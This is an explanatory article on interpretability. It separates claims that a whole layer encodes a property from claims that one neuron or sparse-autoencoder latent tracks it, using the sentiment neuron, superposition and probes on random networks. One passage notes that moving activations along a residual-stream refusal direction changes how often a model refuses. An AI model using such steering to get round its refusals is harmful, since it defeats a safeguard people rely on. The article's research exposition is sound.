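# Representation-level and feature-level claims about what neural networks encode

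## Two kinds of claim about what a network encodes

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study these numbers, often report that a network encodes some property of its input, such as the sentiment of a film review, the truth of a sentence, the year of an event, or a user's intent to do harm. "Encodes" can mean two things here. A representation-level claim is that the property can be recovered from a layer's numbers taken together. A feature-level claim is that one identifiable component tracks the property by itself.

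The two claims are easy to confuse. Failing to find a single component that detects harmful requests does not show that the network fails to encode harm, since the information may be spread across hundreds of components. Similarly, training a classifier on a whole layer to accurately separate true statements from false ones does not identify a single neuron that encodes truth. Exact definitions of the objects involved make both mistakes easier to see.

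### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model, for example, is a network that reads text in short pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector h of n numbers, called the activation. Each coordinate of the activation is a neuron. A direction is a line through the same n-dimensional space. If the unit vector v points along that line, the activation's value on it is v·h, a weighted sum of the neurons. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer with 512 neurons therefore has infinitely many directions, of which 512 are neurons.

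Whether a neuron deserves more attention than any other direction depends on where it is in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two sites in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because the function acts on one axis at a time, the axes matter to the computation, and researchers say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such operation. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and the network would still do the same computation,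 so the stream's individual coordinates are a poor place to look for interpretable units.

### Probes and top-k probes

Let q stand for the quantity under study, which may be binary (harmful or harmless) or continuous (a year). A probe is a small model that a researcher trains, with labels, to predict q from h. The usual kind is linear:

q̂ = w·h + b

Training picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average loss over labelled activations. The loss is squared error for a continuous quantity and cross-entropy for a binary one. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of the mug that a robot has to pick up.

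For a continuous quantity the common score is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − E[(q − q̂)²] / Var(q),

which equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a guess that is always the mean. For a binary quantity, researchers often use precision (the share of the probe's positive verdicts that are right), recall (the share of true positives that it catches) and F1, which combines the two.

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted theirs to k neurons by forcing all other weights to zero, and called the result a k-sparse probe (also known as a top-k probe). When k = 1, it tests a single neuron. Choosing the k neurons is hard because the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with the size of the layer. Researchers usually score each neuron separately, for instance by the difference in its mean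 activity between inputs with and without the property, then retrain the probe on the k highest-scoring neurons. This can miss the best subset, because the neurons that do best alone may not do best together. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran an algorithm that provably finds the best subset, so that a poor ranking of neurons could not be the reason for a low score.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven language models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many properties needed a combination of several neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Precision and recall helped show how closely a neuron matched a property. A neuron with high recall and low precision fires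 when the property is present but also at many other times, so it tracks something broader or several things at once. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron tracks something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text. Even so, the researchers thought the available methods could not conclusively show that a neuron tracks exactly one thing.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

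Many neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the leading explanation for it is superposition. A layer in superposition stores more quantities than it has dimensions by giving each quantity its own direction. Because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, some of these directions must overlap, so a reading of one quantity includes some interference from others. The scheme works when the quantities are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any given input, because overlapping quantities are then rarely nonzero at the same time.

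*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two independent binary quantities, A and B, share a single neuron with value h = A − B. A decoder with a ReLU estimates A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h), and it errs only when both are on. If each is on for 1 per cent of inputs, this decoder reaches an R² of about 0.99 for each. The best linear decoder reaches exactly 0.5, however rare the two quantities are. A linear probe can therefore give mediocre results even when the quantities are stored almost perfectly, so "recoverable" has no definite meaning until the researcher names a class of decoders.

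*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed superposition in small artificial networks. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help with four mutually exclusive cases, each of which calls for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one case, and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

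A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with the symbols simplified, they are

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)

ĥ = Df + b

where E and D are matrices and a and b are vectors of offsets. Each entry fᵢ of f is a latent. The matching column of D is that latent's direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. In words, the encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activity. Training minimises the average over many activations of

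‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. λ sets the balance between them. SAE builders usually hold the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate, with no real gain in sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues trained such models on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The loss doesn't refer to sentiment, truth or any other concept a person might care about. After training, someone looks at the texts on which a latent is most active, often with a language model's help, and makes a feature-level claim about what the latent tracks.

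### Stating the claims

To make a representation-level claim, a researcher first settles on a population of inputs, a class Ψ of decoders, a score and a baseline. The claim is that some decoder in the class beats the baseline on inputs that played no part in fitting it:

score(ψ(h), q) > baseline, for some ψ in Ψ

When this holds, q is decodable by that class. The weakest baseline is the best constant guess, which has R² = 0. A stronger baseline is a predictor that uses the input but not h, such as one that counts the words in the text.

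For a feature-level claim, the researcher names a set of units u₁, …, uₘ, either the neurons of a layer or the latents of a dictionary, and a standard τ. The set has to be in place before any labels for q come into play. The claim is that one unit meets the standard by itself:

score(r(uᵢ(h)), q) ≥ τ, for some i

where r does no more than rescale the unit's value or apply a threshold to it. Selection needs care here. With 131,072 latents and a few hundred labelled examples, some latent will probably fit well by luck, so the winner has to prove itself on fresh inputs.

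The meaning of "tracks" depends on the standard used. Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by F1 score. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. To correspond to the concept "blue", a neuron should be strongly active on the word, stay near zero elsewhere, and push the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from mere presence in the activation to a full explanation of the computation.

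A feature-level claim implies a representation-level claim if the decoder class Ψ is wide enough and τ lies above the baseline. A procedure that reads only unit i is a decoder of h, so Ψ is wide enough if it contains that procedure. For a neuron, the linear class is wide enough, because reading coordinate i is a linear map with a single non-zero weight. A latent is a nonlinear function of h because of the ReLU, so if q is continuous, Ψ must allow a linear map followed by a ReLU. If q is binary and the test is whether the latent exceeds some threshold t ≥ 0, a linear classifier is enough, because the latent exceeds t exactly when the ReLU's input does, and that input is linear in h.

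### Sixty-four mixed variables

The implication does not run the other way. Let s be a vector of 64 independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let q be any one of them. Suppose that a layer of 64 neurons holds

h = Qs

where Q is an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/8 or −1/8. Such a matrix exists. Start with the single entry 1 and double the size six times, each time setting four copies of the last matrix in a square and reversing the signs in the bottom-right copy. Then divide everything by 8.

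Each neuron is now a sum of all 64 variables with weights of ±1/8. Its variance is 64 × (1/8)² = 1 and its covariance with q is ±1/8, so its squared correlation with q is 1/64. Each neuron explains only about 1.6 per cent of the variance of q, but the 64 neurons together determine q exactly. Multiplying each neuron by its weight for q and adding the products recovers q, because the weights for different variables are orthogonal and the other 63 variables cancel. A linear probe on the whole layer therefore reaches R² = 1.

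Top-k probes fall between these extremes. Because the neurons are uncorrelated, any k of them explain k/64 of the variance in q. A top-5 probe explains 7.8 per cent, and it takes 58 of the 64 neurons to pass 90 per cent. If the variables are binary, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, the best threshold on a single neuron guesses q correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A researcher who checked the layer neuron by neuron would correctly report that no single neuron tracks q, and would get the same result for the other 63 variables, even though the layer encodes all 64 without loss.

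This does not involve superposition, because there are as many dimensions as variables and the directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a 45-degree rotation of two variables, after which both neurons respond to both variables and no information is lost. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If someone replaces h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, changing the probe's weights to match keeps every prediction the same. Any invertible change of coordinates therefore preserves linear decodability, but it generally doesn't preserve a claim about one coordinate.

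Whether a sparse autoencoder could undo the mixing depends on how the variables are distributed. If they are sparse, training strongly favors the original axes. For example, when one variable equals 1 and the other 63 equal 0, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 in the original coordinates, but to 8 in the mixed coordinates, where there are 64 numbers of size 1/8. Yao and colleagues express this in terms of symmetry. When each latent is penalized separately, the latents can no longer be rotated freely, only reordered or flipped in sign. But if the 64 variables follow the normal distribution, the mixed variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the originals, and no method that works without labels can tell the two sets of axes apart.

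Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) found something close to the rotation in trained networks. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, they trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on its own output for five generations, and a matched copy on real text. They adapted a sparse autoencoder to each generation, then compared probes on its top 1, 2 or 5 latents with probes on all of them. The probes on all latents stayed close to those of the matched copy. The probes on a few latents got steadily worse, the top-1 probe worst of all, and adapting the autoencoder did not repair them. The information was still there but had become less concentrated. They explain the result with the rotation argument, which they prove for a linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, so the proof shows how such a divergence can arise but not that it must. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, they found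 no lasting loss of concentration after adapting the autoencoder. Each lineage was a single training run, so the Pythia result needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

### "Feature" and "distributed"

The two claims are hard to keep apart because researchers use the word "feature" in different senses. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a property of the input that most people would recognise, while Bricken and colleagues use it for a direction in activation space. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word has since come to mean, most often, a unit of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

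The meaning of "the model has a sentiment feature" depends on what a feature is. If a feature is a property of the input, the claim means only that the model encodes sentiment somehow, which is a representation-level claim at most. If a feature is a direction, the claim means that some weighted sum of neurons varies with sentiment. If a feature is a dictionary unit, the claim means that a particular latent, identifiable by its number, tracks sentiment. The negative claim, "we found no sentiment feature", is even more ambiguous. It could mean that a layer contains no trace of sentiment, or only that no single latent in a dictionary matched it.

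*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses a philosophical distinction between the content of a representation, meaning the condition in the world that it stands for, and its vehicle, the part of the network that carries it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies the same distinction to two influential interpretability papers and finds that both switch between the two senses, using "feature" sometimes for a dog's head in a picture and sometimes for the thing in the network that detects it. In plainer terms, a quantity is what the network may encode, and a direction, a neuron or a latent is a possible place where the network encodes it.

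"Distributed" has a similar problem. People call a representation distributed when no single neuron carries it, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to separate the situations that fit this description. Suppose there are four shapes in four colours, making sixteen objects, and neurons are either on or off. A network could use four neurons for shape and four for colour, and represent a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle". Olah calls this composition. The object is spread over two neurons, but each has a clear meaning. Or the network could give each object an arbitrary pattern over only four neurons, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers. This is superposition at its most extreme, and a linear probe will generally fail to pick out a colour from it. Olah also mentions rotation, but treats it as trivial because it leaves the geometry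 of the code unchanged.

Rotation doesn't matter when studying a representation's geometry, but it makes a neuron-by-neuron search fail, as the sixty-four variables show. A researcher who knows only that a quantity is distributed therefore knows very little about how to recover it. A linear probe on the full layer recovers a rotated quantity exactly, because the quantity lies along one direction. A quantity in superposition may need a nonlinear decoder. Other quantities, such as the days of the week, can require several latents combined.

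### Directions that come from labels

In the example of the sixty-four variables, q lies along one direction, the unit vector v whose entries are the ±1/8 weights for q. This is not enough to support the feature-level claim that v is the unit that tracks q. If the variables are normally distributed, the only way to find v is to use the labels. Every successful linear probe yields a direction, namely its own weight vector. If that vector counted as a unit, every such probe would establish a feature-level claim, and feature-level claims would add nothing to representation-level ones.

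The same procedure would also yield far too many units. The sum of two of the sixty-four variables is decodable, and so is one of them minus three times another. Each such combination has a perfect direction of its own, but nothing about the layer makes it special. Olah gives a more natural example, a network with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour, such as red circles or red squares. A linear probe for "red" will succeed completely, because it can add up the neurons for all the red shapes. Olah argues that this network should not count as having a "red" feature. In the terms used here he is right, because red is decodable but no unit tracks it.

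A probe's weights don't have to point along the direction in which the network stores the quantity. Suppose that a layer of two neurons stores q along (1, 0) and another variable r along (1, 1), so that h = (q + r, r). To recover q, a probe has to subtract the second neuron from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). This vector is at 45 degrees to the direction of q and at a right angle to that of r. Yao and colleagues show that probe weights and storage directions also behave differently under a change of coordinates. They criticise the common habit of treating the two as interchangeable, which people do because software stores both as lists of n numbers.

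Some directions that researchers found with labels, however, can be used to change a network's behaviour as well as to predict the label. Barez and colleagues cite refusal as an example. Moving a language model's activations along a single direction in the residual stream makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. The network's behaviour therefore depends on that direction, however it was found, and a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown this. But as Barez and colleagues also note, successful steering does not mean that the direction is the only representation of refusal or a complete one. Whether any single neuron or latent tracks refusal is a separate question, which researchers can answer by testing the units of a set built without refusal labels.

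## The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim that a single neuron tracks a quantity comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which reported that a network trained only to predict text had developed one neuron for the sentiment of a review. Much of that claim has held up, but it is easy to infer from it that the network keeps its information about sentiment only in that neuron, and that further claim has not held up.

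### One neuron out of 4,096

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens. It had a single layer of 4,096 neurons and read one byte at a time, usually one character in English. Radford and colleagues trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels.

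To see what the network had learned, the researchers ran it over labelled texts and recorded its 4,096 values after the last byte of each. They squashed each value into the range from −1 to 1 and trained a linear probe on the results. The probe reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models. So far, this is a strong representation-level result.

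The researchers found the neuron because they trained the probe with an L1 penalty on its weights, the same kind of penalty that keeps most latents of a sparse autoencoder at zero. OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) says the researchers noticed that the probe used surprisingly few neurons, then found that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, this neuron's final values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

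Radford and colleagues then classified the IMDB reviews using only a threshold on this neuron, and got 92.30 per cent right. A probe on all 4,096 neurons was right on 92.88 per cent. Because the gap was only 0.58 points, they suggested that "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis" is contained in a single number.

The researchers also held the neuron at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about blank packages and broken products. Every negative review contained negative sentences, but some also had positive ones ("Great little item"), perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers printed a handful of random samples and gave no success rate, so the experiment shows that the neuron affects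 the output but not how reliably.

Radford and colleagues did not establish why the network represents sentiment in a single neuron, but they suggested two possible reasons. Sentiment helps to predict the next words of a review, so tracking it improves the network's predictions. An LSTM also updates its state by elementwise multiplication, which may favor aligning quantities with individual neurons; in other words, the state has a privileged basis.

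The residual stream of a transformer has no such basis, and sentiment looks different there. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. The five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, and none was concentrated on a few coordinates. In a zero-shot test on SST, removing a direction of this kind eliminated 76 per cent of a language model's above-chance accuracy. These models therefore represent sentiment along something close to a single direction, but the residual stream has no sentiment neuron.

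### What remains without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new probes on three sets of neurons from the 2017 network, using its published weights. The datasets were SST, IMDB, MR (short film reviews) and CR (short customer reviews of products). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Neurons available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
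|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowers the probe's accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 points, which Donnelly and Roegiest take as a sign that the neuron can interfere. The difference is too small to support that conclusion. SST has about 10,700 sentences and they tested on a fifth of their data, so the rise amounts to about two sentences.

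The bottom row also shows that the neuron alone scores about three points below the full set on the short texts and less than one point below it on IMDB. Radford and colleagues measured the gap only on IMDB, where it is smallest.

Donnelly and Roegiest next looked at how many other neurons it takes to match this one. They removed neurons from the SST probe, starting with those with the largest weights, and accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 were left. They then trained probes on 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons. Most sets beat the sentiment neuron, whose score lay in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about one in 41 random sets of this size includes the sentiment neuron, so its presence cannot explain why most sets did better.

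The comparison favours the groups because a probe with 100 weights can add up many weak signals, unlike a probe with one. A neuron that does nearly as well as a hundred others together is still unusual, though Donnelly and Roegiest found a few that rival it individually. The finding also held up when they trained their own network, which developed a strongly predictive neuron with the sign reversed.

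The researchers deleted the neuron from the probe's inputs only after the network had finished reading. During reading, the neuron could still influence the others at every byte. The results therefore show where sentiment information is located in the final state, but not which neurons the network needed to work out the sentiment. Finding that out would require ablating neurons while the network runs, as in the study of a truth probe discussed later.

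In another test, which bears on what the final state encodes, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text. On SST, the all-neuron probe's accuracy fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, about what it would score by calling nearly every sentence positive. One added word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent. A probe that used each neuron's average over the whole text was hardly affected.

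Donnelly and Roegiest ran this test on the full state, not just the sentiment neuron. But Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, and it may track the sentiment of the last few words rather than that of the whole review. The two usually agree in ordinary reviews, so we can't tell which one the neuron tracks from its accuracy on a standard dataset.

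### Sufficiency and exclusivity

"This neuron tracks sentiment" is a feature-level claim about the sentiment neuron. It is a claim of sufficiency, and its truth does not depend on what the other 4,095 neurons encode. "Sentiment is encoded only here" is a claim of exclusivity, meaning that no decoder in the chosen class can beat the baseline using the other neurons.

Evidence that one neuron is enough to predict a quantity q can be mistaken for evidence that no other neuron encodes it. Suppose two neurons each hold an exact copy of q. Predicting q from the first neuron alone gives R² = 1, and so does predicting it from both. A researcher who sees no gap between these scores may conclude that only the first neuron encodes q, even though the second encodes it equally well.

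Information theory makes the difference exact. Write I(q; x) for the information that x carries about q. Then

I(q; u, R) = I(q; u) + I(q; R | u)

where the last term is what R adds for someone who already knows u. The 0.58 points that Radford and colleagues measured are a rough guide to this term. Exclusivity requires something else, that I(q; R) = 0, and the two copies show that I(q; R | u) can be zero while I(q; R) is as large as possible. To test exclusivity, one has to probe R by itself, as Donnelly and Roegiest did in the middle row of the table. On IMDB, that probe was right 91.77 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for guessing.

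The sentence about "almost all information" could mean that the neuron alone captures nearly all the sentiment information, or that almost none exists outside it. The first reading is right for IMDB but somewhat overstated for shorter texts, and the second is wrong. OpenAI's post is ambiguous in the same way when it says the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal". Donnelly and Roegiest present their finding of sentiment information outside the neuron as contrary to the 2017 paper, but it contradicts only the second reading.

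The L1 penalty discourages nonzero weights, so the probe tends to drop a neuron that mostly repeats what a better one already supplies. The few neurons that remain are enough for the prediction, but the dropped ones may still carry plenty of information, so the probe doesn't show that only the remaining neurons encode sentiment. Fixing the sentiment neuron's value during generation doesn't show this either, because other neurons may also affect the text. Steering along the refusal direction has the same limitation.

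Sentiment is also widely spread in more recent models. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares probes on a Qwen language model with half a billion parameters. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, a probe on the full state was 89.11 per cent accurate, and a probe restricted to a small subspace of emotion directions was 81.88 per cent accurate. Even probes on random seven-dimensional subspaces averaged 63.08 per cent.

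### Single cells and populations

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that in the 1960s, long before the sentiment neuron was found, Lettvin and Konorski independently proposed that single cells or small groups of them might stand for particular things. Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to one's grandmother, and the idea became known as the grandmother cell. In 1972 Barlow argued that perception depends on a small number of active neurons in a mostly silent population. The opposing view, that every neuron helps to encode many concepts, came to machine learning in the 1980s through Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's work on parallel distributed processing. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) calls these the local and distributed hypotheses and says that most neuroscientists now hold the distributed one.

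Recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes revived the idea of the grandmother cell, a single cell that represents one person. One cell became known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron because it responded to different pictures of the actress, though it also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that such cells respond to only 1 to 3 per cent of pictures on average, and that their firing reveals who is in a picture but generally not which picture it is. The review explains this by sparse coding, in which a small assembly of cells represents each person and a grandmother cell is the extreme case of an assembly of one. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich's history of the idea, rejects this compromise, arguing that a cell whose firing has a meaning of its own cannot, by definition,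 belong to a population code.

In that argument, a cell is meaningful by definition only if no other cell is selective for the same thing. But a cell can be highly selective even if thousands of others are selective for the same thing. An electrode samples a tiny fraction of the brain's cells, so finding one that responds to a particular actress suggests that there are many. The sentiment neuron fits the middle position best, because it is a selective unit among many others that carry the same information less clearly.

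### Neurons against dictionaries

If networks store quantities in superposition, the directions in a learned dictionary should make better units than neurons do. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, with 481 participants in three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that don't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. For some participants the units were all neurons, 80 from each network, and for others they were all dictionary directions.

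The researchers matched each direction to a neuron. They took the 300 images that most activated the neuron, used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the whole layer's activity on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Non-negative matrix factorisation is related to the sparse autoencoder and allows no negative numbers.

For ResNet50, participants were right 78.8 per cent of the time with neurons and 83.5 per cent with directions. But some trials were too easy because participants could spot that all the contrasting images showed, say, monkeys. When the researchers matched the categories of the two sets of images, the gap widened, with participants right 76.2 per cent of the time with neurons and 85.1 per cent with directions. For VGG16, the figures were 77.1 and 81.5 per cent. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when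 participants saw directions, but there was no significant difference when they saw neurons.

This is only moderate evidence against neurons being the best units for people to interpret, since participants still did far better than chance with them. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly found 100 random latents significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. Colin and colleagues showed participants only images from near the top of each unit's range, and a unit can look coherent there while responding to unrelated things at lower levels. They also fitted each dictionary to images selected using a single neuron, and suggest that future work test dictionaries fitted to a layer's activity in general.

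Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead judged units by how few of them are needed to account for a behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, such as its preference for "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They used 300 pairs of sentences to score each unit's influence on this preference, and called the most influential units a "circuit". They then ran two tests on 40 further pairs. In the first, they kept the circuit and set all other units to their average values. In the second, they set the circuit's units to their average values and kept the rest. If the circuit is perfect, the whole preference remains in the first test and disappears in the second.

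Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden neurons, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoders still did slightly better, until a more accurate way of scoring influence closed the gap. With that method, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also much smaller with hidden neurons than with MLP outputs, and the results were competitive with those of sparse autoencoders.

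This is good evidence for neurons as a basis, but weaker evidence for single neurons. The number of a verb involves a small population of two hundred neurons. Averaging them out removes almost all of the preference, so together they pass a test of exclusivity that nobody ran on the sentiment neuron, but none of them is sufficient alone. The paper's closest parallel to the sentiment neuron is a neuron in layer 23 that seems to make the model name a capital. On 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, rescaling that neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But for the Dallas question, the paper lists three other neurons that appear to have the same role.

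*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) takes this further by using groups of neurons as the units of analysis. An unsupervised method splits a layer's activity into these groups, which do about as well as sparse autoencoders on interpretability benchmarks and better at steering. A neuron can belong to several groups, which would help explain why it responds to several things.

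Neurons and dictionaries also overlap, even though they are compared as alternatives. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. In late layers, roughly half of the active latents were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. A neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a latent's, but neurons did worse when the examples came from their full activation range.

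Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on 1,500 two-word phrases shows a weakness in using probe scores to support a claim about one neuron. Sparse probes on neurons detected the phrases with a mean AUC of 0.988, so they ranked a text with the phrase above a text without it nearly 99 per cent of the time. But the text that most activated each selected neuron almost never contained the phrase, compared with 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder latents.

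## Linear probes on random and trained vision networks

The probes on the sentiment network had to beat a guess that ignores the text, which is right about half the time. Probes on networks with random weights often beat a baseline this low. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) gives an example from nuclear physics, classifying particle-detector data. Probes on two kinds of network with random weights did far better than a naive classifier, and training helped one kind noticeably less than the other.

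If a linear probe also succeeds on a random network, its success can't show that a trained network learned to represent anything. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) develops this objection for vision networks and proposes three further tests.

### Why random features are enough

The underlying mathematics comes from Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing inputs with a similarity function, called a kernel. It can fit very flexible curves but is slow on large datasets. Rahimi and Recht replaced the comparisons with random waves. For each input x, they computed many numbers of the form

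ψᵢ(x) = √2 cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

with random wᵢ and bᵢ, and then fitted an ordinary linear model to these numbers.

To see why this works, take a quantity q that varies smoothly with the input. One can write q as a weighted average over all possible waves,

q(x) = E[β(w, b) ψ(x; w, b)]

where β says how much each wave contributes. Now draw d waves at random. Just as a poll estimates the opinion of a whole population, the average over the sample,

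q̂(x) = (1/d) Σ β(wᵢ, bᵢ) ψᵢ(x)

estimates the average over all waves. But q̂ is just a weighted sum of the d random numbers, so a linear probe can compute it, using the weights β(wᵢ, bᵢ)/d.

The error shrinks as d grows. Let K be the largest value a wave can take and R² the average of β², which is small if q is smooth. The expected squared error is then at most K²R²/d. From this, Kutluozen and colleagues derive that

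d ≥ K²R² / (εδ)

waves are enough to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With K² = 2, R² = 1, an error of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula asks for 4,000 waves. This is a cautious bound, and fewer will often do.

The waves do not depend on q. All the information about q is in the probe's weights, which the researcher fits to labels. A wide layer with random weights is similar, but with ReLUs instead of cosines, so a linear probe on it can recover almost any smooth quantity, given enough neurons and labelled examples.

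Smoothness matters in practice. On a dataset of forest types, Rahimi and Recht's linear model with 5,000 random waves had an error rate of 11.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for an exact kernel machine. They found that random waves work well when a model can interpolate between examples, and less well when it has to memorise them.

### Linear world models and three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this situation with a stricter property, which they call a linear world model. Let q now be a vector of k quantities, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. A network has a linear world model of q if its activation is

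h = Wq + μ + ε

where μ is a constant vector, ε is uncorrelated with q, and the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wq, for some small σ². In words, the chosen quantities have to account for most of the variation in the activation. Being decodable is much easier, since a probe can succeed when the quantities account for only a sliver of it.

Their main diagnostic, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around. The researcher fits the best linear prediction of the activation from the quantities, ĥ = Aq + c, and computes

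R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

The ordinary probe score is then the forward R². In the earlier layer of sixty-four mixed variables, each variable has a forward R² of 1 but contributes only 1/64 of the layer's total variance, so its reverse R² is about 0.016.

A low reverse score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. If a layer varies about equally in all directions, no small set of quantities can account for much of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues show that k quantities cannot account for more of the variance than the layer's top k principal components, the k perpendicular directions along which the activation varies most. They therefore also report the reverse R² as a share of this ceiling. For one of the sixty-four variables, the reverse R² and the ceiling are both 1/64, so the share is 100%.

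In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar compared vision networks with monkey brains by introducing a reverse measure, which tests how well neural responses predict a network's units. The best networks explained about half the variance in the responses of a macaque visual area, but those responses often failed to predict the networks' units. Prediction from one monkey to another worked equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the parts of the networks that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better.

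The next diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions in which the layer varies most are related to q. The researcher takes the top k principal components, rescales each to variance 1, and computes the average share of their variance that is linear in q. For the last diagnostic, transfer to a new condition, the researcher trains the probe on, for example, images in one visual style and tests it on images in another. A network with a linear world model of q should score high on all three diagnostics, so low scores rule out such a model, though high scores don't prove that one exists.

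### Random and trained networks in a simulation

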